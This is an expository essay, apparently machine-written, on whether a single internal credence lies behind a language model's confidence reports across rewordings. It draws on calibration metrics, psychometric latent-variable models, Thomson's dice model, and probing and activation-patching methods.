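# Testing whether one internal state lies behind a language model's confidence across rewordings

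## How a model's confidence is read, and how rewording changes it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Several methods turn a model's output into a confidence score, an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Developers use these scores to decide when a system should answer, decline to answer or pass the question to a person. The scores often change when only the wording of the prompt changes, so it is unclear whether one internal state lies behind them.

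In a stark example from *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) asked Mistral Large, a model with 123 billion parameters, which element with a name from Greek mythology has the symbol Ti. They kept the question the same but worded the accompanying instruction in ten ways, including "Answer the question with minimal words" and "Provide an answer for the question without explanation". All ten answers meant titanium. After each one, they asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct, and it gave 1.00 five times and 0.00 five times.

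A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. On the realist reading, the model's credence that the element is titanium is a single internal state that helps cause all ten reports. The wording distorts how the model expresses that state as a number. On the instrumentalist reading, a single figure such as 0.5 summarizes the ten reports and is useful for predicting the next one, but it need not match any state inside the model.

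Confidence reports that jump between 0 and 1 when a question is reworded don't settle whether one internal state lies behind them, because someone who believes in such a state can always suppose that the rewording distorts the report enough to explain the jump. Evidence from inside the model could settle the question, but researchers have to compare that evidence with some measure of the output, and the available measures differ a good deal.

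### Measures taken from the output

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *answer probability* is the probability the model assigns to its answer. For an answer of several tokens, researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), so that long answers do not score low merely because they are long. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores the square root of 0.36, or 0.6.

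*P(True)*, a method Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the model judge its own answer. The researcher shows the model the question and the proposed answer, offers "True" and "False" as replies, and divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of the two.

*Agreement among sampled answers* can measure confidence without access to the model's probabilities. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) asked a model each question in several wordings and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer as its confidence. If two replies are Athens and one is Paris, the confidence in Athens is about 67%. Researchers can also repeat one prompt with random sampling and count how many replies match.

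*Stated confidence* is the number or label the model gives in reply to a question about how sure it is.

These methods measure different things. Answer probability is the probability of a particular string of words. A model that would name titanium every time can still give the word "titanium" alone a low probability if it would normally begin its reply with "The element is". P(True) and stated confidence reflect a judgement about the answer, and agreement describes behaviour over many runs. In the titanium case, answer probability stayed between 0.79 and 1.00 under the ten instructions, while P(True) ranged from 0.01 to 0.84.

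The measures can move in opposite directions. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked several of them through the same conversations, in which a user asked again, agreed with the model or proposed another answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, stated confidence fell over successive turns, even where accuracy stayed flat, while answer probability often rose on the same turns. P(True) hardly moved unless the user proposed a plausible wrong answer. When the model then switched from a right answer to a wrong one, P(True) dropped by 0.85 on average. Tran concludes that measures that behave this way cannot all estimate one underlying confidence. A realist can accept this, because one measure might track the credence while the others track something else. The follow-up messages also added pressure or new information, so they are not rewordings.

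### Calibration, AUROC and R-squared

Three statistics recur in the experiments. A confidence measure is *calibrated* when its values match how often the answers are right. For example, of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the bins' gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers it contains.

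*AUROC* is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Here, right answers are the positive cases and wrong answers are the negative ones. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer scores higher in three of them, so AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would not change it.

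Researchers use *R-squared* when they predict a quantity, such as stated confidence, instead of a yes-or-no property. It is the share of the variation in that quantity that the predictions account for. If a model states confidences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three questions and the predictions are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the squared errors add up to 0.02. The squared distances of the stated confidences from their mean add up to 0.18, so R-squared is 1 − 0.02/0.18, or about 0.89.

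A confidence measure can do well on ECE and AUROC while ignoring the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator that responds only to how hard a question is. It reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, though it would give the answers "titanium" and "tin" the same confidence. They therefore added three scores for how confidence responds to wording and meaning. *Robustness* is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence across instructions, averaged over questions. *Stability* is the same calculation across differently worded answers that mean the same thing. *Sensitivity* is how much larger the change in confidence is between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

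They applied these scores to ten methods of estimating confidence, eleven models and four sets of factual questions. Average robustness was high, from 0.86 to 0.99 depending on the method and the question set. For stated confidence it was 0.986, which corresponds to a typical standard deviation of 0.014. The titanium question, with a standard deviation of 0.5, is therefore far from typical. The average somewhat overstates robustness, because it covers only the instructions under which the answer kept its meaning, which were between 64% and 88% of the total.

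High robustness is also limited support for the realist, because a model that answered "95" to everything would be perfectly robust. A credence in a proposition should stay the same when only the wording changes, and it should change when the proposition does. Most of the methods failed the second requirement. Stated confidence, for example, had a sensitivity of only 0.03 to 0.08, so it barely distinguished one answer from a rival.

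### Five changes to the prompt

Studies of prompt sensitivity often do not distinguish between changes to the question, the instruction around it, the answer, the confidence request and the response format.

Rewording the question tests whether two sentences with the same meaning lead the model to the same assessment. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, "What part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food?" becomes a question about which region of the gastrointestinal tract initiates these changes. But the new question may mean something slightly different. Swapping in synonyms cut the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 74% to 62% on a set of school science questions, and freer paraphrase cut it to 53%. Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewordings destroyed the meaning, in which case a change in confidence may be appropriate.

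Changing the instruction around the question, as in the titanium case, avoids that problem, but it can also change the model's accuracy. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small open models on two single-sentence classification tasks. Moving the task instruction away from the text it applied to lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 percentage points. If confidence fell along with accuracy, that would not be evidence of a distorted report. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) varies the question and the instruction separately, using 30 paraphrases of each question and several wordings of the instruction.

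Rewording an answer tests whether a model's confidence depends on the proposition or on its wording. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave models two correct forms of the same answer to trivia questions and asked for a probability. On average, models gave the dataset's main form a probability 0.114 higher than the first alternative in its list. The difference disappeared when the two forms happened to be identical. The main form matched the models' own correct answers 77% of the time, compared with 18% for the alternative, so familiar phrasing seems to raise stated confidence even when the proposition is the same. The increase was about twice the 0.056 by which models rated a right answer above another model's wrong one.

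The confidence request comes after the question and answer, so on the realist reading the credence should already be in place. Any variation from rewording the request would then have to arise in the *readout*, the later computation that turns an internal state into a report or choice. Xia and colleagues tried seven versions of the request and found that robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, a sixfold rise in the typical standard deviation. But their seven versions mix changes of word ("probability", "certainty", "confidence") with changes of scale and with verbal labels. Reports under the different words and scales correlated more closely with each other than with the verbal labels, and models with 32 billion parameters or fewer gave the least consistent reports.

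Much of that drop may therefore be due to the remaining kind, a *format change*, which alters the type of response, such as a number, a label or a choice to pass, so that even the tokens the model must produce are different. A state that governed all these formats would be a better candidate for a credence than one that governed only the choice of numerals.

The response format also distorts stated confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) varied only the numerical scale, using six main models that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, three values accounted for 78% to 92% of each model's reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. On a scale from 0 to 73, where round numbers have no special role, 71% to 83% of reports still fell on multiples of five. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60,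 the reports bunched near the top instead of spreading over the new range. These patterns look like habits in the choice of numerals, and a realist would attribute them to the readout. They also mean that a stated number gives little detail about whatever lies behind it.

Switching from decimals to percentages had a smaller effect. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's test on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, four of five models shifted by less than 0.10, and all five remained heavily overconfident. With decimals, their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points and their answer probability by 25 to 60 points. Some prompts yielded no usable report. Under one paraphrase of the task, Mistral-7B almost never gave a readable number on three of the five datasets.

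Verbal labels also have to be converted to numbers before they can be compared with numeric confidence. Xia and colleagues converted "Likely" to 0.7, based on a survey of how people understand such words. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead gives a range beside each of ten labels, and "Likely" covers 0.6 to 0.7. A fixed conversion assumes that a label means much the same wherever a model uses it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested a related assumption for hedges such as "I think", in 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge they computed the average agreement among sampled answers, then used that average to predict agreement in new sentences. The predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and by 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets, so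 some of the disagreement between a model's numeric and verbal confidence may come from the conversion.

### The same answer in different surroundings

A cleaner test keeps the answer's wording fixed and changes only the text around it. Kim and Kang did this for answer probability with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets. Each model first produced an answer under a prompt that also requested a probability. They then computed the answer probability of that same string both after the original prompt and after the question alone.

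| Measure, averaged over 20 model–dataset pairs | Mean value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Answer probability after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.702 |

Stated confidence ranks answers better than answer probability in one context and worse in the other. The change in AUROC matters more for the realist than the change in the mean. If each context only rescaled a single credence, the answers would keep their order and AUROC would stay the same. AUROC changed in the same direction in all 20 pairs, which rules out simple rescaling for answer probability, but not a latent-variable model in which each measure is also affected by factors specific to it.

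Kim and Kang added the parts of the prompt one at a time and found that an instruction to give only a short guess raised AUROC by 0.109. Asking for a probability changed it by −0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the prompt is only a question, the probability a model assigns to a short answer probably depends a good deal on whether the model would open with a short answer.

Measured confidence also depends on whether an answer is attributed to the model or the user. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed identical answers in either the model's turn of a chat or the user's. Across six open models, confidence was higher on average for answers in the model's turn, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with verbal labels. The gaps varied widely between models. In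 the same order, they were 7, 35 and 46 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, and 11, 1.5 and 2.5 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. If changing the speaker shifted one credence, all three measures should change, and they do. But the changes are so uneven that the realist also needs a separate readout for each format in each model.

### Layers, probes, patching and steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At each token position, every layer computes a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, from the output of the layer below at that position and earlier ones. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an *activation*. Because layers never use later positions, the activation at the last token of a question cannot depend on the answer that follows.

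A *probe* is a small model that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. This gives w·h + b, where h is the activation, w the weights and b the constant. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the answer is right, the probe then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights on examples where they know the truth and test them on other examples. The weights define a *direction* in activation space, along which the probe's output rises or falls.

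The token a probe reads determines what it can detect. Xia and colleagues tested a probe that reads the last token of the question. It scored 1.00 for stability and 0.00 for sensitivity because it runs before any answer exists, so its output could not depend on the answer. Another probe, which reads the last token of the answer, responded to both the answer and its wording. For a question about lenses, it gave "Concave lens" a score of 0.07 and "Concave" a score of 1.00. Several later experiments use the *post-answer token*, the one directly after the answer.

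A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the property in the examples used to fit it. Tran fitted a probe to predict whether first answers were right, then applied it unchanged to the rest of the conversation. In Qwen2.5-7B, its output rose both when the model switched to the right answer and when it stuck to a wrong one. This pattern did not hold on new questions in four of the other models. Researchers are therefore interested in *transfer*, a probe's success on wordings other than those used to fit it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), for instance, fits a probe on plain answers and then, using new questions, tests it on answers that begin with "Simply put" or "In other words".

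Even a probe that transfers shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two prompts, one that draws a stated confidence of, say, 0.9 and one that draws 0.3. They copy an activation from the first run into the same place in the second and let the second run continue. If the stated confidence rises from 0.3 towards 0.9, something in that activation affects it. If it doesn't change, the activation may be irrelevant, or other positions may hold the same information and compensate.

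*Steering* adds a direction to the activations, replacing h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets its strength. Researchers can take v from a probe's weights, or from the average difference between activations on high-confidence and low-confidence prompts. They then check whether the model's reported confidence changes as expected. A very large α can push activations far outside their normal range and garble the output, so a convincing result needs moderate values of α and a comparison with random directions of the same size.

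## What a single credence behind many wordings would predict

Researchers looking for a credence inside a language model must first say how it would affect the model's reports. Psychologists have worked on a similar problem for more than a century. They cannot observe intelligence or extraversion, so they infer them from answers to test questions. They treat each trait as a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model links to the observed scores. The same kind of model can describe confidence reports, with wordings in place of test questions.

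### One credence, different reports

Let xᵢⱼ be the confidence a language model reports on question i under wording j. The simplest measurement model is

xᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼθᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here θᵢ is the credence that the answer to question i is right. The constant aⱼ is the amount that wording j adds to every report. The loading bⱼ is how much the report under wording j rises when the credence rises by 1. The error eᵢⱼ covers everything else that affects the report on question i under wording j.

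Suppose one wording has a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, while another has a = 0 and b = 1. With no error, a credence of 0.4 produces reports of 0.7 and 0.4, and a credence of 0.8 produces reports of 0.9 and 0.8. The reports differ by 0.3 on one question and by 0.1 on the other, even though each pair comes from a single credence. Disagreement between wordings is therefore not evidence against a single credence.

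Neither aⱼ nor bⱼ in the equation depends on the question, so each wording must apply the same rule of distortion to every question. If all the loadings are positive, every wording should rank the questions in the same order, apart from error. The titanium case fits this badly, because offsets large enough to produce it would have shown up on other questions, where reports typically varied very little. The realist therefore has to attribute nearly all of the titanium result to error. This is acceptable occasionally, but a realist who does it whenever reports disagree no longer predicts anything.

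The straight line is a simplification, since reports cannot go below 0 or above 1 and tend to bunch at a few round numbers. The scale of θ is also arbitrary, because doubling every θᵢ and halving every bⱼ would leave the predicted reports the same. So even a perfect fit could not show that a θ of 0.7 means a 70% degree of belief.

### Local independence

If the credence is the only thing the reports have in common, fixing it should leave them with nothing in common. Take all the questions on which the credence is exactly 0.7. The reports on them will still vary because of error. But a question with an unusually high report under one wording should be no more likely than the rest to have a high report under another. This property is *local independence*, which Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, describes as one of the most common ways to define a latent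 variable. For K wordings of the same question, it requires that

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ) × … × P(xₖ | θ), with k = K

A weaker version requires only that the correlations between reports vanish once the credence θ is fixed. If the credence and the reports are each scaled to have a variance of 1, the correlation between any two wordings equals the product of their loadings λⱼ on that scale. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, give a correlation of 0.72. If researchers observed 0.85 instead, a correlation of about 0.50 would remain after they held the credence fixed, and something else would have to connect the two wordings. Perhaps both ask for a percentage, and the model rounds up to 95 on the same questions.

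Three wordings are too few for a test, because researchers can choose three loadings to match almost any three positive correlations. Four wordings have six correlations but only four loadings, so the correlations must satisfy r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃. Xia and colleagues' finding that numeric reports agreed better with each other than with verbal labels does not by itself violate this condition, because the labels may have a lower loading. If two label wordings agreed closely with each other and poorly with every numeric wording, the realist would need a second latent variable.

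Bollen also explains that local independence assumes that the errors are independent and that no report influences another report or the latent variable. Reports may influence each other within a single conversation, because the model can repeat an earlier "90%". Researchers therefore need to put each wording in a fresh conversation.

Even then, the latent variable might not be a credence. If a model's confidence depended only on how hard the question was, as it does in Xia and colleagues' simulated estimator, all the wordings would share that one cause and local independence would hold, even though difficulty is not a degree of belief in any particular answer. To rule this out, researchers have to vary the answer as well as the question, so that θ has a separate value for each proposition.

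### Whether a latent variable has to be real

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that this kind of measurement model, called *reflective*, makes sense only if the latent variable exists. In a reflective model, the scores depend on the latent variable. Being dominant, for example, leads people to agree that they would make good military leaders. In a *formative* model, the latent variable is built from the scores. Socioeconomic status, for example, is a weighted combination of income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases a person's status, not the other way round.

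The equation for xᵢⱼ is reflective, meaning that it treats the credence as producing the reports. In a formative model, the credence would be a weighted sum of the reports, w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + …, with no assumption that anything produced them.

For Borsboom and colleagues, a researcher who chooses the reflective model already takes the view that the variable comes before the scores. They also point out that a psychologist who concludes from test scores that John is more intelligent than Jane may be mistaken, and that the measurement model gives the probability of such a mistake. But the psychologist can only be wrong if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent. And if intelligence were nothing more than the score on a particular test, two tests would measure different things by definition, so it would make no sense to ask whether they measured the same thing.

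Likewise, anyone who says that a rewording distorts a language model's confidence assumes that there is an undistorted value. But this argument is about what users of a latent-variable model have to believe, and they may be wrong. Borsboom and colleagues stress that a good fit does not prove that the variable exists. In one of their examples, people toss coins, a researcher scores the tosses as if they were test answers, and the results fit a standard latent-variable model perfectly.

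Correlations also do not establish whether the underlying variable is a graded credence or a cruder state in which the language model either knows the answer or does not. A statistical model with one continuous latent variable can imply the same means, variances and correlations as one with two distinct types.

An instrumentalist can avoid the whole argument by adopting a formative model. *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014) does this for general intelligence, which psychologists call g. It starts from the mutualism model, on which abilities such as memory and language strengthen one another as a child develops, so test scores correlate without a common cause. On this account g is an index with no causal role, so there is no point in searching for its basis in genes or the brain, and the choice between indices depends mainly on how well each predicts. An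 instrumentalist can treat the average of a language model's confidence reports in the same way.

### From differences between people to states of one system

A measurement model fitted to many people describes how they differ, and Borsboom and colleagues warn against treating it as a description of what happens inside any one of them. They imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence.

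Statistics for a group may also fail to describe its individual members. Suppose people at John's level of intelligence have a 0.70 chance of getting an item right. This could mean that John would succeed in 70% of independent attempts, or that 70% of the people at his level always succeed and the other 30% always fail. To find out which, a tester would have to give John the same item many times and erase his memory after each attempt. Molenaar and colleagues simulated people whose responses followed different models, some with one latent variable and some with two or more. A model with only one or two latent variables still fitted the group's data very well.

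Height explains both why some people can reach higher shelves than others and why one person can reach a higher shelf in platform shoes. Nobody has shown that intelligence likewise explains both differences between people and changes in one person.

Weinberger objected to the idea that a latent variable could cause differences between people without being a cause within any of them. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) summarizes and replies to his argument. Weinberger relies on Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which do(θ = t) means setting θ to t from outside rather than observing that value. On this theory, a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one subpopulation, and Weinberger takes that to include at least one individual. So if differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores, then changing the intelligence of some person, say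 John, should change his scores.

Borsboom answers that a position on such a latent variable is only a position relative to other people. If John's value is 1, he is one standard deviation above average. An intervention could bring him to 0 either by making him less intelligent or by raising the average by one standard deviation and leaving him unchanged. The measurement model does not distinguish between the two. By contrast, whether John smokes does not depend on what other people do, so an intervention on his smoking has to change him. Borsboom does not find the purely relative interpretation plausible or desirable, but he argues that logic permits it.

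Much of this dispute no longer applies when the "items" are wordings and a single language model answers them. In the equation, i now stands for a question, so θᵢ varies between states of one system. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that each new conversation starts from the same state, with no trace of earlier prompts. Researchers can therefore ask the same question in the same words 500 times, average out the randomness in how the program picks tokens, and see how the wording affects the answers to that question.

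Researchers have to keep the sampling settings the same across rewordings. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) notes that the user's choice of temperature, which controls how evenly probability is spread over the possible tokens, changes how often each reply appears. The paper suggests sampling from the full distribution at a temperature of 1, the usual value in training.

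Researchers can also intervene on one question at a time. If they found the state that carries the credence, they could raise the credence while the model considered titanium, without changing its assessment of any other question. Borsboom's alternative of moving the rest of the population would not change the credence, because a credence of 0.9 in one proposition, like one person's smoking, does not depend on the others the way a rank does.

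Part of the warning still applies, because a measurement model fitted to 1,000 questions describes how the questions differ, and the processes behind the reports may vary from question to question. One state might govern the reports on well-known facts while several govern those on arithmetic. Averaging an intervention's effect over all questions could hide this, so researchers also need to look at its effect on individual questions. If they pool data from several language models, the whole warning applies, because a pattern of differences between language models need not describe any one of them.

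### Why correlations cannot reveal a single cause

The psychologist Charles Spearman argued that the pattern of correlations among mental tests proved that there is a general factor of intelligence. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, reproduced the pattern with dice. Each test score was the total of a set of dice, and some dice counted towards several tests. If two tests use n₁ and n₂ dice and share l of them, their scores correlate at l/√(n₁n₂). One pair used 20 and 21 dice and shared five, which gives a correlation of 5/√420, or 0.244.

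Thomson's ten tests used 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 counted towards two to five, so there was no general factor. Yet the correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a comparison set that did have one. Thomson estimated that telling the two apart would require testing more than 1,000 people. He and his students then threw the 145 dice 36 times to simulate testing a class of 36 boys, and the results passed Spearman's test for a general factor.

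Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand. His later version leaves them to chance, and Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, sets out the algebra. Suppose there are N small, independent causes of equal strength, and each wording draws on a random share of them, pⱼ for wording j and pₖ for wording k. The two wordings should have pⱼpₖN causes in common, so the expected correlation is

rⱼₖ = pⱼpₖN / √(pⱼN × pₖN) = √(pⱼpₖ)

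If there are 1,000 causes and three wordings depend on 81%, 64% and 49% of them, the correlations between the wordings are exactly what a single credence with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would produce.

| Shares of the causes | Expected causes in common | Correlation | Product of loadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% and 64% | 518 | 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.8 |
| 81% and 49% | 397 | 0.63 | 0.9 × 0.7 |
| 64% and 49% | 314 | 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.7 |

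In a language model, the small causes might include how familiar the names in a question are, how long the question is, and how far the best answer is ahead of the next, none of which is a credence. About 254 of the 1,000 causes would affect all three wordings, but this shared set would shrink as more wordings were added, which is a problem for a realist who wants to call its total the credence. If ten wordings were each affected by a random half of the causes, any two would still correlate at 0.5, but on average only about one cause in the thousand would affect all ten.

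Collecting more reports does not solve the problem. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a statistical notebook, notes that Thomson's model can come arbitrarily close to the correlations of a factor model, which explains scores by a few latent variables. *Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and calls the two "statistically indistinguishable", even though they give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

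The notebook suggests a geometric test instead. If each question is plotted as a point whose coordinates are its expected reports under the different wordings, a single latent variable should put all the points on a straight line. Thomson's model does not seem to require this. Researchers could run the test on a language model because they can average out the randomness in sampling. But the points would no longer lie on a line if a wording consistently shifted the reports for particular questions, and the titanium case suggests that some wordings do. Points off the line would therefore be evidence against strict realism, but not against a version that allows such effects.

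Tredoux objects that Thomson has only divided the general factor into smaller parts. Each small cause can contribute to any test, so each is itself a small part of general ability, and the shares pⱼ play the same role as Spearman's loadings. Tredoux asks why Thomson may treat many small general factors as real if his critics may not treat one g as real. The objection is fair as far as test scores are concerned, because both descriptions fit them equally well.

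In a language model, though, the two descriptions lead to different predictions about interventions. If there is one credence, changing it should shift the reports under every wording. If there are a thousand small causes instead, changing one should shift the reports only slightly, and only under the wordings that depend on it.

### What would make an internal state a credence

Even a state that affected every report might not be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like state, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

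The first is accuracy. What researchers decode from the state should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. For credences, they would measure this with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster can expect the best score only by reporting its actual credence. One such rule, the Brier score, penalizes a forecast of x by (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and by x² if it is false.

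A probe can be accurate without tracking truth, because many other properties correlate with truth in any practical set of examples, such as being easy to verify online. Levinstein and Herrmann retested probes that had classified statements about common facts as true or false with more than 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

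Coherence is the standard most relevant to rewording. The decoded credences should roughly obey the laws of probability, and sentences with the same meaning, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should get the same value. This requirement applies to the internal state, so the model's reports could still vary even if the state met it. Coherence also isn't enough to show that a probe has found the model's beliefs, because a probe that detected whether most Westerners believe a sentence could be coherent too.

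Uniformity requires one decoding method to work for every subject. If true statements raised a probe's output for cities and lowered it for numbers, researchers could decode each subject separately, but the state would not be uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities can change when the statements contain a negation. Herrmann and Levinstein also describe uniformity as a practical requirement, since researchers could do little with a code that changed unpredictably. With better decoding methods, researchers might find order that a linear probe misses, so a failure of uniformity is weaker evidence against belief than a failure of accuracy.

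Finally, the model has to use the state to compute its output. Suppose researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, that is evidence that it uses the state. Such tests are generally difficult, because the same belief can lead to opposite outputs depending on whether a model is informing or deceiving someone. The prediction is clearer for stated confidence, which should rise with the credence if the model is trying to report it.

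Keeling and Street defend three claims about whether researchers are right to attribute credences to language models. Their semantic claim is that researchers who do so generally mean it literally. Many of these researchers want honest models, and they worry that a model might become well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has a confidence of its own to be honest about.

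Their metaphysical claim is that such credences plausibly exist but the evidence is inconclusive. Probes can predict better than chance whether a sentence is true, but the state they detect need not be a belief. If a model had desires whose strength correlated with truth, a probe could detect those instead. And a state that marks sentences as true or false need not come in degrees, as a credence does.

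The third, epistemic claim is that even if language models have credences, the usual methods may fail to measure them. Keeling and Street first consider equating a model's credence with the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether a proposition is true. That leaves out other affirmative answers, such as "sure" and "absolutely". Dividing the total probability of affirmative tokens by the total for affirmative and negative tokens includes these answers but leaves out "probably". There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably", because "probably" already expresses a degree of confidence.

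A language model can also give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and a rule based on either question would favour one phrasing arbitrarily. The measurement model partly solves this by estimating θ from all the phrasings together. But Thomson's small causes would also yield an estimate of θ, so researchers would still need independent evidence that a credence lies behind it.

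### Belief without an internal representation

The four standards assume that a credence is an internal state researchers could find, an assumption many theories of belief don't make. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's choices satisfy certain rules of consistency, we can describe the person as maximizing expected utility with a unique set of credences. Economists often treat credences as nothing more than part of this description. Keeling and Street call that view behaviourist and contrast it with the mentalist view that credences are real psychological states that help explain behaviour. They think researchers usually have the mentalist view in mind when they attribute credences to language models.

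Herrmann and Levinstein concede that many accounts of belief require no internal representation, and that people explained each other's behaviour by beliefs long before anyone could look inside a brain. They give practical reasons for looking inside language models. Researchers can see and change every activation, whereas in 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein considered the models' behaviour too limited to infer beliefs from. It was unclear whether the models had preferences, and paying them for good forecasts would have been pointless.

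The behaviourist reply limits what a failed search could prove. If researchers found no single state behind the reports, a language model might still have credences in Savage's sense. But the realist reading requires credences that help cause the reports, and these would not.

The behaviourist also needs the model's choices to be consistent. If a model accepts a bet under one wording and refuses it under an equivalent one, the behaviourist may have to settle for a range of credences or a different credence in each context. The realist need not expect to find the credence in a single direction at a single layer, because a pattern spread over several layers and token positions could still count as one state if researchers could change it as a unit and every report changed with it.

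### A ladder of claims

Evidence from inside a language model can support four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Information about confidence is decodable: under a given wording, a probe can predict from activations how confident the model will be or whether its answer is right.
2. The information is coded alike across wordings: the same probe, with the same weights, works under all of them.
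3. One state causes the reports: a question affects confidence through the same internal state under every wording.
4. That state behaves as a credence should.

Decodability is an easy requirement to meet. A probe fitted separately to each wording might use entirely different weights each time. Such a probe would also succeed if Thomson were right, since it could add up whichever small causes produced the model's confidence under that wording.

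A shared code means that a linear probe, w·h + b, gives roughly the same value for a question under every wording, with w and b unchanged. The natural test is whether a probe trained on one wording transfers to others. A probe on the question or answer tokens passes trivially if only a later confidence request is reworded, because the request cannot affect those activations. The test is informative when researchers reword the question, the answer or an instruction that comes before them. Even then, the model might not use the information the probe finds when it reports its confidence.

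To show that one state causes the reports, researchers have to intervene on it. The reports always share at least one cause, the question itself, so the realist needs a *common mediator*, one internal state through which the question affects confidence under every wording. The measurement model predicts the effect of changing that state. For the two wordings with loadings of 0.5 and 1, raising the credence by 0.2 should raise the reports by 0.1 and 0.2. If researchers hold the state fixed and switch to another question, the reports should not change. If they follow the new question anyway, the question also affects them by another route. Researchers can also patch the state from a run with one wording into a run with another and check whether it has the same effect there.

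An instrumentalist can accept that a model's confidence can be decoded from its internal states and that it is encoded the same way for every wording. Instrumentalists and realists first disagree over whether a single internal state drives the confidence the model expresses across wordings. Even if one does, that state might be only a tendency to sound sure or a measure of how familiar the topic is.

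To count as a credence, the internal state should also differ between rival answers and rise with evidence for an answer. Its values for a proposition and its negation should add up to about 1. It should guide choices as well as reports, and choices can help determine the scale, which reports alone leave open. For example, if a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and a pass earns nothing, a model that maximizes its expected score should answer only when its credence is above 0.5.

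## Probes tested on reworded questions and answers

Researchers have tested for a shared code by fitting probes on one wording and applying them to another. Whether a probe that transfers detects a credence depends on what it was fitted to predict. Most of these probes were fitted to predict whether an answer is right.

### How the transfer test works

To test whether a probe transfers from wording A to wording B, researchers first divide the questions into a training set and a test set, keeping all wordings of a question in the same set. Otherwise the probe could match a reworded question to its training version and output the label it learned for that version.

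Researchers run the language model on the training questions in wording A and record the activation at one layer and one token position, such as the last token of the answer. They then fit the probe's weights w and constant b, using only the training questions to choose the layer. They freeze the probe, including any rescaling of the activations, because re-centring the activations for wording B would erase any constant shift caused by the rewording. They then apply the frozen probe to the test questions in wording B. The procedure is the same when they change the instruction instead of the question or answer.

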